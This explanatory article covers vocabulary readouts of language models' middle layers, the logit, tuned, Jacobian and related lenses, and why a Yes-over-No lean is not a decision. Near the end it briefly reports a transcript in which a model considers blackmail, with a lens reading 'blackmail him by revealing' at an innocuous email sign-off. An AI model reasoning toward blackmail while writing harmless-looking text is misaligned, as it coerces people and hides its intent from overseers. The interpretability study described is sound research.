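# Reading a language model's answer from its middle layers: vocabulary readouts, yes/no leans and the depth at which an answer can be said

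## How a language model's hidden state is turned into words

A vocabulary readout, or lens, translates a language model's internal state into words partway through its computation. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It computes these probabilities in stages, each of which produces a long list of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A readout converts the list at any stage into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary. For a yes/no question, a researcher can then check whether "Yes" ranks above "No" halfway through the computation, before the model has written anything.

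Readouts belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a network produce its behaviour. They take little compute to run, and people easily read too much into them. How far to trust one depends mostly on a few facts about how these models turn numbers into words.

### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens. Models differ in how they divide text into tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four.

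The model keeps one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, at each token position, which is a token's numbered place in the text. Each vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2 and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. At first, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in the largest GPT-2 and 34 in the Gemma model. In each layer, attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) arranges the resulting vectors in a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. A lens can translate the vector in any cell.

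Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector. Each computes a result and adds it to what is already there. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the starting vector and the output of all previous layers. Write h_0 for the starting vector at one position, a_k for what attention adds in layer k, and m_k for what the multilayer perceptron adds. After layer ℓ the stream holds

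h_ℓ = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same sum in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Like most authors, they leave out the normalization inside each layer to keep the notation simple.

Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out what earlier layers wrote in this way. A word that can be read with a lens in the middle layers can therefore be gone by the last layer.

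The single running sum, or residual stream, is the standard design, but the model family described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream and mixes its parts between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over naturally to several.

### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer the model turns the vector h at each position into a prediction:

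softmax(W_U norm(h))

The model first rescales the hidden state vector to a standard size (norm). The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To compute a token's score, called its logit, the model multiplies the token's row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token's rank is its position when the logits are sorted from highest to lowest, so the token with the highest logit has rank 1.

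Papers report lens results as logits, probabilities or ranks, and the choice affects how a result should be read. Softmax preserves order, so ranking tokens by logit or by probability gives the same ranking. But a token can rank 5th out of 50,257 and still have a probability close to zero if the top token takes nearly all of it. Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself and only the differences between logits matter. For a yes/no question, the natural measure is therefore the lean, which is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No.

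The model does this last step at every position, including those in the middle of the user's question, where nobody needs a prediction. Only the prediction at the final position supplies the next token of the reply. The software then appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on lenses for thirteen philosophy graduate students, and predictions at every position were among the things that confused the students.

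### The same step, applied early

The first of these lenses comes from a blog post. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and put them through the model's own last step, as though they had come out of the top. This is the logit lens:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The lens changes only the subscript in the formula and requires no training or labelled data. *TriLens* (2026) writes the lens in this form, but some surveys, including *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leave out the normalization. In practice the normalization should stay in, because W_U was trained on vectors that had already passed through the final normalization, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains.

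On GPT-2, the middle layers yielded something close to a developing guess, though there was no guarantee they would yield anything but noise. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, or words that were right only in their part of speech. A reasonable candidate appeared somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refined it. nostalgebraist's main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" partway up and the model's final prediction was a comma, where the actual text has "billion". After "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model predicted the correct "oregressive". Northeastern's teaching page *Week 1* has a tidier example, in which the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" decodes, from lower layers to higher, as "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet".

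Each layer's top word doesn't show how the other words rank, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank that each layer gave to the model's eventual first choice. That token was usually near the top by the middle layers, even when it was not yet first. One exception was a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it, stopping just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the word ranked poorly until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the earlier "plasma" to copy it, yet in most layers the lens at the final position showed no sign of the answer.

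The result can also depend on the choice of measure. nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after one layer the decoded distribution already looked more like the output than like the input token. Readers suggested checking how highly the input token itself still ranked. Its rank was often in the hundreds or thousands out of some fifty thousand tokens, so it was well below the top prediction but had not been discarded.

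### Why the middle layers are legible at all

The logit lens relies on the middle layers using the same coordinates as the last one. If the direction that W_U scores as "trumpet" stands for something else at layer 12, the lens will wrongly print "trumpet" there.

The mathematics doesn't require a model to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. nostalgebraist describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. Its vectors would hold the same information, but the logit lens would return nonsense. Real models tend to keep their coordinates for two reasons. Each layer adds to the stream, so it is easiest for a layer to leave the coordinates alone. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few drastic ones. This plausibly explains why the lens works on GPT-2, but it describes only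 a tendency, and other models follow it less well.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable on several open models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT, its top word was often the input token. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) reports an example from OLMo3-7B in which the readings are mostly word fragments until layer 24 of 32. A garbled reading can mean either that the layer holds no answer or that it holds one in a format that W_U does not fit. To deal with this, two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, insert a correction for each layer before the last step.

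### A model with two axes

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of only two numbers, a vocabulary of two tokens, Yes and No, and no normalization. The row of W_U for Yes is (1, 0), so the logit of Yes is the first number in the residual stream. The row for No is (0, 1), so the logit of No is the second number.

The hidden state at a middle layer is (1, 2). The logit lens gives Yes a logit of 1 and No a logit of 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 27% for Yes and 73% for No. A later layer adds (3, 0), making the hidden state (4, 2). Yes now has a probability of 88%, and the model answers Yes.

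The middle reading was calculated correctly, but from an incomplete sum. The layers above may still reverse a lean at one layer, so that lean is not a decision.

A second toy model has the same W_U and the same middle-layer state, (1, 2), but its middle layer stores evidence for Yes on axis 2 and evidence for No on axis 1. The later layer only swaps the two values to match the order W_U uses. It adds (1, −1), which gives (2, 1), and the model again answers Yes. The evidence already favoured Yes in the middle layer, but the lens gives 73% for No, as it did for the first model, so that reading alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

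Putting normalization back changes the margins. A common kind divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the first model, this gives 65% for No in the middle and 65% for Yes at the end. The order of the words stays the same at each point, but the apparent growth in confidence from 73% to 88% disappears, because it came entirely from the second vector being longer.

A language model's vocabulary has several tokens for "yes", with and without a capital letter and with and without a leading space. To follow yes and no through the layers, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's variants. For the Chinese-made Qwen model, it also includes the Chinese words.

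### What a readout is not

The words decoded from successive layers all come from a single pass at a single position, and the whole pass yields one prediction. A column that starts with No, wavers and ends with Yes is therefore not a series of draft replies, even though it resembles a train of thought. The model has no option to reply from an intermediate layer such as layer 20. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes, each through every layer.

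Belrose and colleagues write the model's output as the last step applied to h_ℓ plus everything the remaining layers add, and the logit lens as the same expression with those additions set to zero. In that narrow sense, the logit lens reveals what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer, which is the usual description and the one Barez and colleagues give. *What do your logits know?* (2026) accordingly uses the term "pseudo-logits". But zero is an arbitrary choice. Belrose and colleagues point out that a model may come to rely on the average contribution of its later layers as a constant. If the later layer in the first toy model added (3, 0) on every input, the logit lens would always leave out those three points for Yes, tilting every reading towards No.

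The lens also doesn't show what the model would answer if someone stopped it and asked. Asking means adding a question to the text. The tokens of that question go through every layer and can draw on earlier positions by attention, so the answer can differ from what the lens shows.

The lens can miss content in the hidden state, and it can also show words that the model doesn't use. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for content that a ranking of words won't show. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The state (here, Texas) could be read both at the city's name and at the position where the answer comes out, but edits to the vectors indicated that the model used it only at the city's name.

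Researchers also use several tools besides lenses. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden vectors to detect one chosen property. Ablation sets part of the internal state to zero or to an average value and measures how the output changes. Patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from a run on another prompt. When Lincroft and colleagues moved a vector from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model's prediction changed from Rome to Paris. Concept injection adds a vector that represents a concept to the model's internal state, often to see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used this method to test models' reports about themselves.

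Saying is a separate matter from all of this. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, distinguish content that a model is in a position to put into words from content that it merely happens to put into words on one occasion. With that distinction there are four different things one can claim about an answer inside a model:

- It is readable: a named lens finds it at some layer by a stated criterion, such as rank.
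- It is used: changing it inside the model changes what the model goes on to produce.
- It is sayable: the model holds it in a form from which it can name it if the context asks.
- It is said: the model writes it.

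## Three methods of reading a middle layer as words

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both designed to recover content that the logit lens misses. They correct the middle layer's vector in different ways, and for the same vector one can rank Yes above No when the other does not.

### Content that the logit lens misses

With a third axis added to the two-axis toy model, the row of W_U for Yes is (1, 0, 0) and the row for No is (0, 1, 0), so neither row gives any weight to axis 3. Suppose a middle layer holds (0, 0, 2). The logit lens gives both Yes and No a logit of 0, so the lean is zero. A later layer then copies axis 3 into the Yes axis by adding (2, 0, 0). The final vector is (2, 0, 2), and the model answers Yes with a probability of 88%.

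The middle layer held the evidence all along, and the logit lens left out the copying step. A Jacobian is a way of writing that step down. It is a table of slopes for a function that turns one vector into another: the entry in row i and column j gives the change in output number i per unit of change in input number j. The later layer here keeps all three numbers and adds the third to the first, so its Jacobian is

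J = [1 0 1; 0 1 0; 0 0 1]

with semicolons between the rows. This is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, plus a single 1 for the copying. Multiplying (0, 0, 2) by J gives (2, 0, 2), and the model's last step now puts Yes ahead by 2, exactly as in the final output.

The match is exact only because the toy layer is linear. In a real model the slopes change with the input, so a single matrix per layer can only approximate what the later layers do. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in how they choose that matrix.

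### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues learn the correction from examples. Their lens is

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

where A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ a fixed vector, one pair for each layer. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is called affine. The constant b_ℓ stands in for the average of everything the later layers add. The matrix A_ℓ deals with drifting coordinates. When Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the vectors vary together at different layers, the patterns grew less alike the further apart the layers were, often with a sharp change at the last one.

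To train the pair, they run text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and compare the lens's probabilities with the model's final ones. They adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ to shrink the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from the other. A_ℓ starts as the identity and b_ℓ as zero, so training begins from the logit lens. The target is the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, rather than a correct answer, so training does little to push the lens toward information the model itself lacks.

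The correction made a large difference on the models where the logit lens had failed. Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits because the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, despite the models' very different sizes. The tuned lens had much less of this bias, and it predicted text better than the logit lens on every model family they tried. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On chat conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

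The choice between these two lenses may matter less on yes/no questions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and found no sign that the change affected its results. That check used one training run per lens and only a few depths.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction that involves no training on the model's predictions. They measure slopes like those in the toy example inside the real model and average them:

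J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t' is the final vector at position t'. The average, E, runs over many prompts, over all positions t, and over every t' at or after t. The lens then applies the model's own last step to the corrected vector:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

With J_ℓ set to the identity, this is the logit lens. The computation goes as follows:

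1. Run the model on a passage of text and store the vector at every layer and position. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand passages of 128 tokens, similar to the text on which models are first trained.
2. Pick one number in the final vector, say number i, and add it up over all positions. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find slopes, then gives the effect on this sum of a small change to any number in any stored vector. One backward pass covers every layer. A change at position t can affect only position t and those after it.
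3. Average these slopes over the positions t. The result is row i of the matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for every number in the final vector, which takes 1,600 backward passes per passage for the largest GPT-2.
5. Average the matrices over all the passages.

The recipe sums over the later positions, while the formula averages over them. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also write the formula with a sum. If the passages are equally long and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. The choice of which layer to stop at has more effect. Gurnee and colleagues measured slopes up to the second-to-last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

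The same calculation can also start from the token. Multiplying a token's row of W_U by J_ℓ gives a vector in the middle layer's coordinates, called the token's J-lens vector. Murphy and Brostow describe it as the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, at that position or later. In the toy model, the vector for Yes is (1, 0, 1) and the vector for No is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying their difference, (1, −1, 1), entry by entry with (0, 0, 2) and adding the results gives the same lean of 2. Apart from the normalization, a yes/no lean in the Jacobian lens is therefore a measurement along one fixed direction per layer.

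### Why the slopes are averaged, and why over later positions

A slope from a single prompt reflects both what a piece of content generally leads the model to say and how the model uses that content for this prompt. For example, a little more "France" in the middle layers pushes the model towards "Paris" when the question is about a capital city and towards "euro" when it is about currency. Averaging over many prompts should largely cancel these specific uses, leaving the tendency to say "France".

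On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses with only ten prompts, and the remaining 990 brought modest gains. But using one average for all contexts is still crude. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries a finer version that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the slopes separately in each.

Later positions are included because a model often retrieves information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves information about Jordan, including "basketball", at the word "Jordan". But "basketball" is a poor guess for the next word, so a lens built only on next words is unlikely to show it there. Slopes that reach three or four positions ahead do pick it up.

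It is less clear how much the later positions contribute in practice. Gurnee and colleagues tested variants that used only the present position or only later ones, and called the results fairly consistent. Nanda reads the same results as showing that the present-position variant only mildly beats the logit lens, so that later positions account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) split up the average on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs were a position paired with itself, and others involved a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, much of the text.

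Yan and colleagues then counted the places in the grid of layers and positions where a known intermediate concept appeared in the lens's top ten. With the full lens, the concept appeared in 18.7 places on average. Keeping only each position's effect on itself lowered this to 17.1, and keeping only the effects on other positions lowered it to 15.0. Using only the strongest fifth of all pairs raised it to 22.1. So on this model, the later positions helped somewhat, and most of the weak long-range effects in the average acted as noise.

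### What each lens estimates

| Lens | Corrected vector | Source of the correction | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h_ℓ | None | What the layers so far have written in output coordinates |
| Tuned lens | A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ | Training to match the model's final prediction | What the model will probably output at this position |
| Jacobian lens | J_ℓ h_ℓ | Slopes averaged over prompts and later positions | What this content tends to make the model say, here or later |

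Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They group the logit and tuned lenses together as estimates of the next token, and treat the Jacobian lens separately as a description of how the current vector influences the output.

In the earlier toy example, a later layer adds 3 points to Yes on every input. The tuned lens learns this constant as part of b_ℓ. The Jacobian lens leaves it out because a constant has a slope of zero, and the logit lens leaves it out too.

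In the other case, the toy model has a fourth axis that no later layer uses. A later layer sometimes uses attention to add 2 points for Yes from an earlier position, and in ordinary text axis 4 is 1 whenever this is about to happen and 0 otherwise. The tuned lens, which is trained on final outputs, will learn to convert axis 4 into 2 points for Yes, so at (0, 0, 0, 1) it correctly forecasts that Yes will be ahead by 2. The Jacobian lens gives a lean of zero, which is also correct, since changing axis 4 would not change the output. The evidence for Yes is not yet at this position, even though the tuned lens's reading could be taken to mean that it is.

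A lens fitted by regression and a lens made of averaged slopes would have the same matrix under two conditions: the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and the final vector is a function of the one middle vector. Yan and colleagues point out that the average Jacobian then equals the slope that ordinary least-squares regression would find. The case with the fourth axis breaks the second condition because the output also depends on an earlier position, so the two lenses can differ. Gurnee and colleagues use this theorem to motivate a related method, but they note that real activations break both conditions.

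### The comparison on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor the predicted next word. The sets covered two-step factual questions, questions in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, passages that evoke an unnamed idea, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. The researchers fixed one position in each prompt in advance and checked how high the concept ranked there at any layer.

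The Jacobian lens recovered more of the concepts than either of the other lenses on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions and the evoked ideas, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the evoked ideas and the couplets, where the next token at the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break.

A question about the colour of a planet shows the typical pattern. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward. Some of its lists included "Mars", but guesses at the answer dominated them. Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead and find the tuned lens less useful than the logit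 lens for following a computation.

A concept can rank high in a lens's readout even if the model doesn't compute with the direction the lens found. To test this, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's vectors and measured how much the output changed. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the others. Some of that advantage results from how the Jacobian lens is built, since averaging slopes favours directions to which the output is sensitive. Swapping one concept for another is a stricter test because it has to produce one particular new answer. The Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded substantially more often on this test, on Claude models of three sizes.

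The order reverses when the test is agreement with the model's own next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth because it is trained for this agreement. The Jacobian lens is worst, and through most of the network it is further from the final prediction than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, and it does follow from what the lens estimates. But it also makes a Jacobian-lens lean a poor forecast of the model's next word, so the tuned lens is better for forecasting.

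Even that forecast can mislead in the early layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's token directions were nearly the same as the logit lens's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). When the researchers removed the tuned lens's bias term b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, the two lenses gave almost identical readouts. The tuned lens's early advantage therefore came almost entirely from that term. On a yes/no question, this term could put Yes ahead in the early layers of every prompt, including prompts where the model goes on to answer No.

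### Replication on Qwen

Anthropic collected commentaries on the paper from outside researchers, including Dehaene, Naccache and Nanda. Nanda's commentary came with an attempt to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He and two junior researchers fitted the lens on 25 passages, leaving out each passage's first four tokens, which had unusually large vectors. They had to write new prompts suited to a weaker model, and they scored the lens by how highly it ranked the intermediate concept.

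Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, but his results on the six kinds of prompt were mixed. The questions in other languages and the misspelled words replicated. The prompts meant to evoke an idea scored poorly, but he counts them as a success because the scoring allowed only one correct word and he saw related words ranked high in the examples. On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept did change the answer, but swapping the answer's own direction always worked better, which leaves open whether the model used the intermediate concept. He suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The couplets and the arithmetic failed to replicate, and he says experimenter error or the weaker model could be the cause. Two clear successes out of six support the method less strongly than the Claude results do, though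 the differences in model and prompts make a direct comparison hard.

The lens took little effort or compute to build. A coding agent given the paper did most of the work well, and fitting a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, on four passages took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs.

The same group later worked on the early layers, where the Jacobian lens mostly gives noise. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) keeps the method but changes the backward pass. It treats certain nonlinear parts of the network, such as the rescaling factor in the normalization, as constants, so that fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. At the word "Jordan" in the basketball prompt, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the new lens and at layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. The change did not help on the smallest models tested, and its benefit grew with model size. Some of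 the noise in early layers therefore comes from the Jacobian lens and not from the model, which affects any claim about where an answer first becomes readable.

### The test on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 gave results unfavorable to the Jacobian lens at nearly every layer. A self-described beginner fitted the lens to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The code passed two sensible checks. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when J was set to the identity, and its slopes agreed with those measured by nudging the network directly.

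The main metric was the rank each lens gave the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens ranked it better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, where the two lenses were one rank apart at the remaining layer. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it between 1 and 43 throughout. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved its early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

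A poor result on this metric alone is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because the tuned lens was built to recover the next token and the Jacobian lens came last on that task in Anthropic's own comparison. A second metric provides stronger evidence. At one layer, it measured how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. The Jacobian lens should do well on this metric because it is built from effects on later positions. In the small model it was behind by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which means that it gave those tokens several thousand times less probability. In the medium model the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth, although an advantage on later tokens should have narrowed it.

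This counts against the idea that the Jacobian lens forecasts upcoming text, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the lens finds unspoken concepts, which the test did not examine. The next five tokens of an ordinary passage are mostly common words that depend on grammar and on text still to come, whereas the lens shows content that the model is in a position to mention. Raw probabilities also penalize an overconfident lens, even when its ranking is reasonable, and the logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models. The models' small size may matter too. Murphy and Brostow compared J-lens vectors across 23 language models and found that agreement between model families rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so models this small may have a less developed version of the structure.

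The GPT-2 test also exposed a problem with rank as a measure. The model's last step adds a bias to each token's logit, and a token's bias is the same at every layer and under both lenses. Across tokens, this bias had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. A lens can therefore give a common word a good rank while extracting nothing from the vector. When the experimenter subtracted the bias, the logit lens's typical rank at the lowest layer went from 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still gave better ranks at every layer, but much of its apparent success at early layers had come from common words.

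A variant of the Jacobian lens that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix entries beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But its top choices across all 60 prompts were only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces.

### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses score single tokens, so they can show a concept only if it has its own token. "Yes" and "No" do, but the reasons behind an answer often don't. On a transcript in which a model considers blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black" and "ext", and a reader has to guess the rest. The concepts a lens can show therefore depend partly on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, some of which mean "what does this mean", a phrase that has no single token in an English vocabulary. Nanda's group found that these tokens appeared on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences.

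Adding up the vectors for a phrase's parts gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". Gurnee and colleagues tried two other methods, one of which was the template lens. They took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that lead up to each word and stop just before it. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors at the stopping point, subtracted the average for all the other words, and corrected for how the vectors vary in general. On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens did sharply worse as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about level. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as expected, since both learn from what the model is about to output.

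The oracle lens doesn't need a list of words. One trained model proposes short phrases for a middle-layer vector, another turns each phrase into a vector, and the phrases are judged by how well their vectors together rebuild the original. In the blackmail transcript, it produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an innocuous word in an email's sign-off. Across a set of transcripts, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the vectors, leaving most of it undescribed.

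Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, look for a method that needs less computation. Their Concept Lens takes the high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens of a phrase and has the model complete each phrase with the prompt in context. It then derives a vector for each completed phrase and scores it against the vector under study. They tested it on five open models with 2,400 prompts, each involving an unstated concept several tokens long. The method ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average when built on the Jacobian lens, and for 54.5% when built on R-lens. A template lens did so for 21.7%, but its fixed list contained only 25.7% of the concepts, so it found most of the concepts it could have found.

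Concept Lens was also limited mainly by the difficulty of finding candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the method ranked it in the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Because the candidates come partly from the prompt, a plausible phrase in the list is weak evidence about the vector, and the evidence has to come mainly from the score. In one pair of examples, the model answered that Noor is the youngest to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. The lens ranked "youngest person" first for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" first for the contradictory one.

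## Why a ranking of Yes over No is not a decision

Yes and No each have their own token, so any lens can score both at any layer. One will nearly always score higher than the other, even if the text is a recipe with no question in it. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer.

The lean at layer ℓ, L_ℓ, is the logit of Yes minus the logit of No in a given lens. A lean is a decision if its sign stays the same from layer ℓ to the last layer and changing the lean would change what the model writes. Reading the remaining layers is enough to check the first condition, but checking the second requires intervening on the vector at layer ℓ.

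A lean toward Yes or No in a single readout may not be a decision, because both words may be far from the top of the list. Leans can also put a set of inputs in the right order and still mislead, because zero may be the wrong cutoff between Yes and No.

### Two words far down the list

Suppose the lens gives four tokens the following logits at some middle layer, and the rest of the vocabulary is negligible.

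| Token | Logit | Share over all four tokens | Share between Yes and No |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9 | 73% | |
| a | 8 | 27% | |
| Yes | 3 | 0.2% | 88% |
| No | 1 | 0.02% | 12% |

The lean is 2, which gives Yes a probability of 88% if the next token has to be Yes or No. That figure would stay at 88% if the logit of "the" rose from 9 to 90, even though the probability of Yes over the whole vocabulary would fall. The lens ranks Yes above No, but neither is a likely next token at this layer.

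*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examines models that detect fake news by answering with the letter A or B. It computes their confidence both over the full vocabulary and over the two letters alone. The choice made little difference at the last layer, but in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so the study bases its conclusions on the upper layers.

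A simple check is to add up the probability on the answer options. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) defines this as the sum over the options' distinct first tokens. In the example above, the sum is 0.2%. The sum is sensitive to exactly where scoring begins. For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the median sum was 0.93 on one set of prompts, but 0.04 when scoring began after a prefix that the options share.

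A lean can still be informative when the sum is low. The layer may hold evidence about the answer even at a position where "the" and "a" rank highest. Comparing leans across many questions can show whether it does.

### A perfect ranking in which every answer is No

In a hypothetical set of eight questions, the four whose correct answer is Yes have leans of −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 and −2.5 at some layer, and the four whose correct answer is No have leans of −3.0, −3.5, −4.0 and −4.5. The Yes question has the higher lean in all 16 possible pairs of a Yes question and a No question, so the AUC is 1. But every lean is below zero, so going by the sign gives No for all eight questions, which is wrong for the four whose correct answer is Yes.

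Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments such as whether a faint tone was present, treats the order of the cases and the place of the threshold as separate matters. It assumes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the evidence for the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the share of Yes cases that get a Yes, F is the share of No cases that wrongly get one, and z turns a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

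d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A positive criterion c means reluctance to answer Yes. Two models can have the same accuracy and opposite criteria. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time.

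In the eight cases, the average leans are −1.75 and −3.75, with a midpoint of −2.75. Moving the threshold from zero to −2.75 sorts every case correctly. The leans don't change and the AUC is still 1, so the move corrects the criterion without adding information about any particular question.

The formulas give a different result if they use only the answers. With eight Noes, H and F are both zero and z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) handles such cases with a standard correction, adding a half to each count and one to each total. H and F then both become 0.1, so d' is zero. Moving the threshold to −2.75 raises d' to 2.56 under the same correction, although the eight leans have not changed. When a model gives the same answer to everything, its sensitivity therefore has to be measured from the leans.

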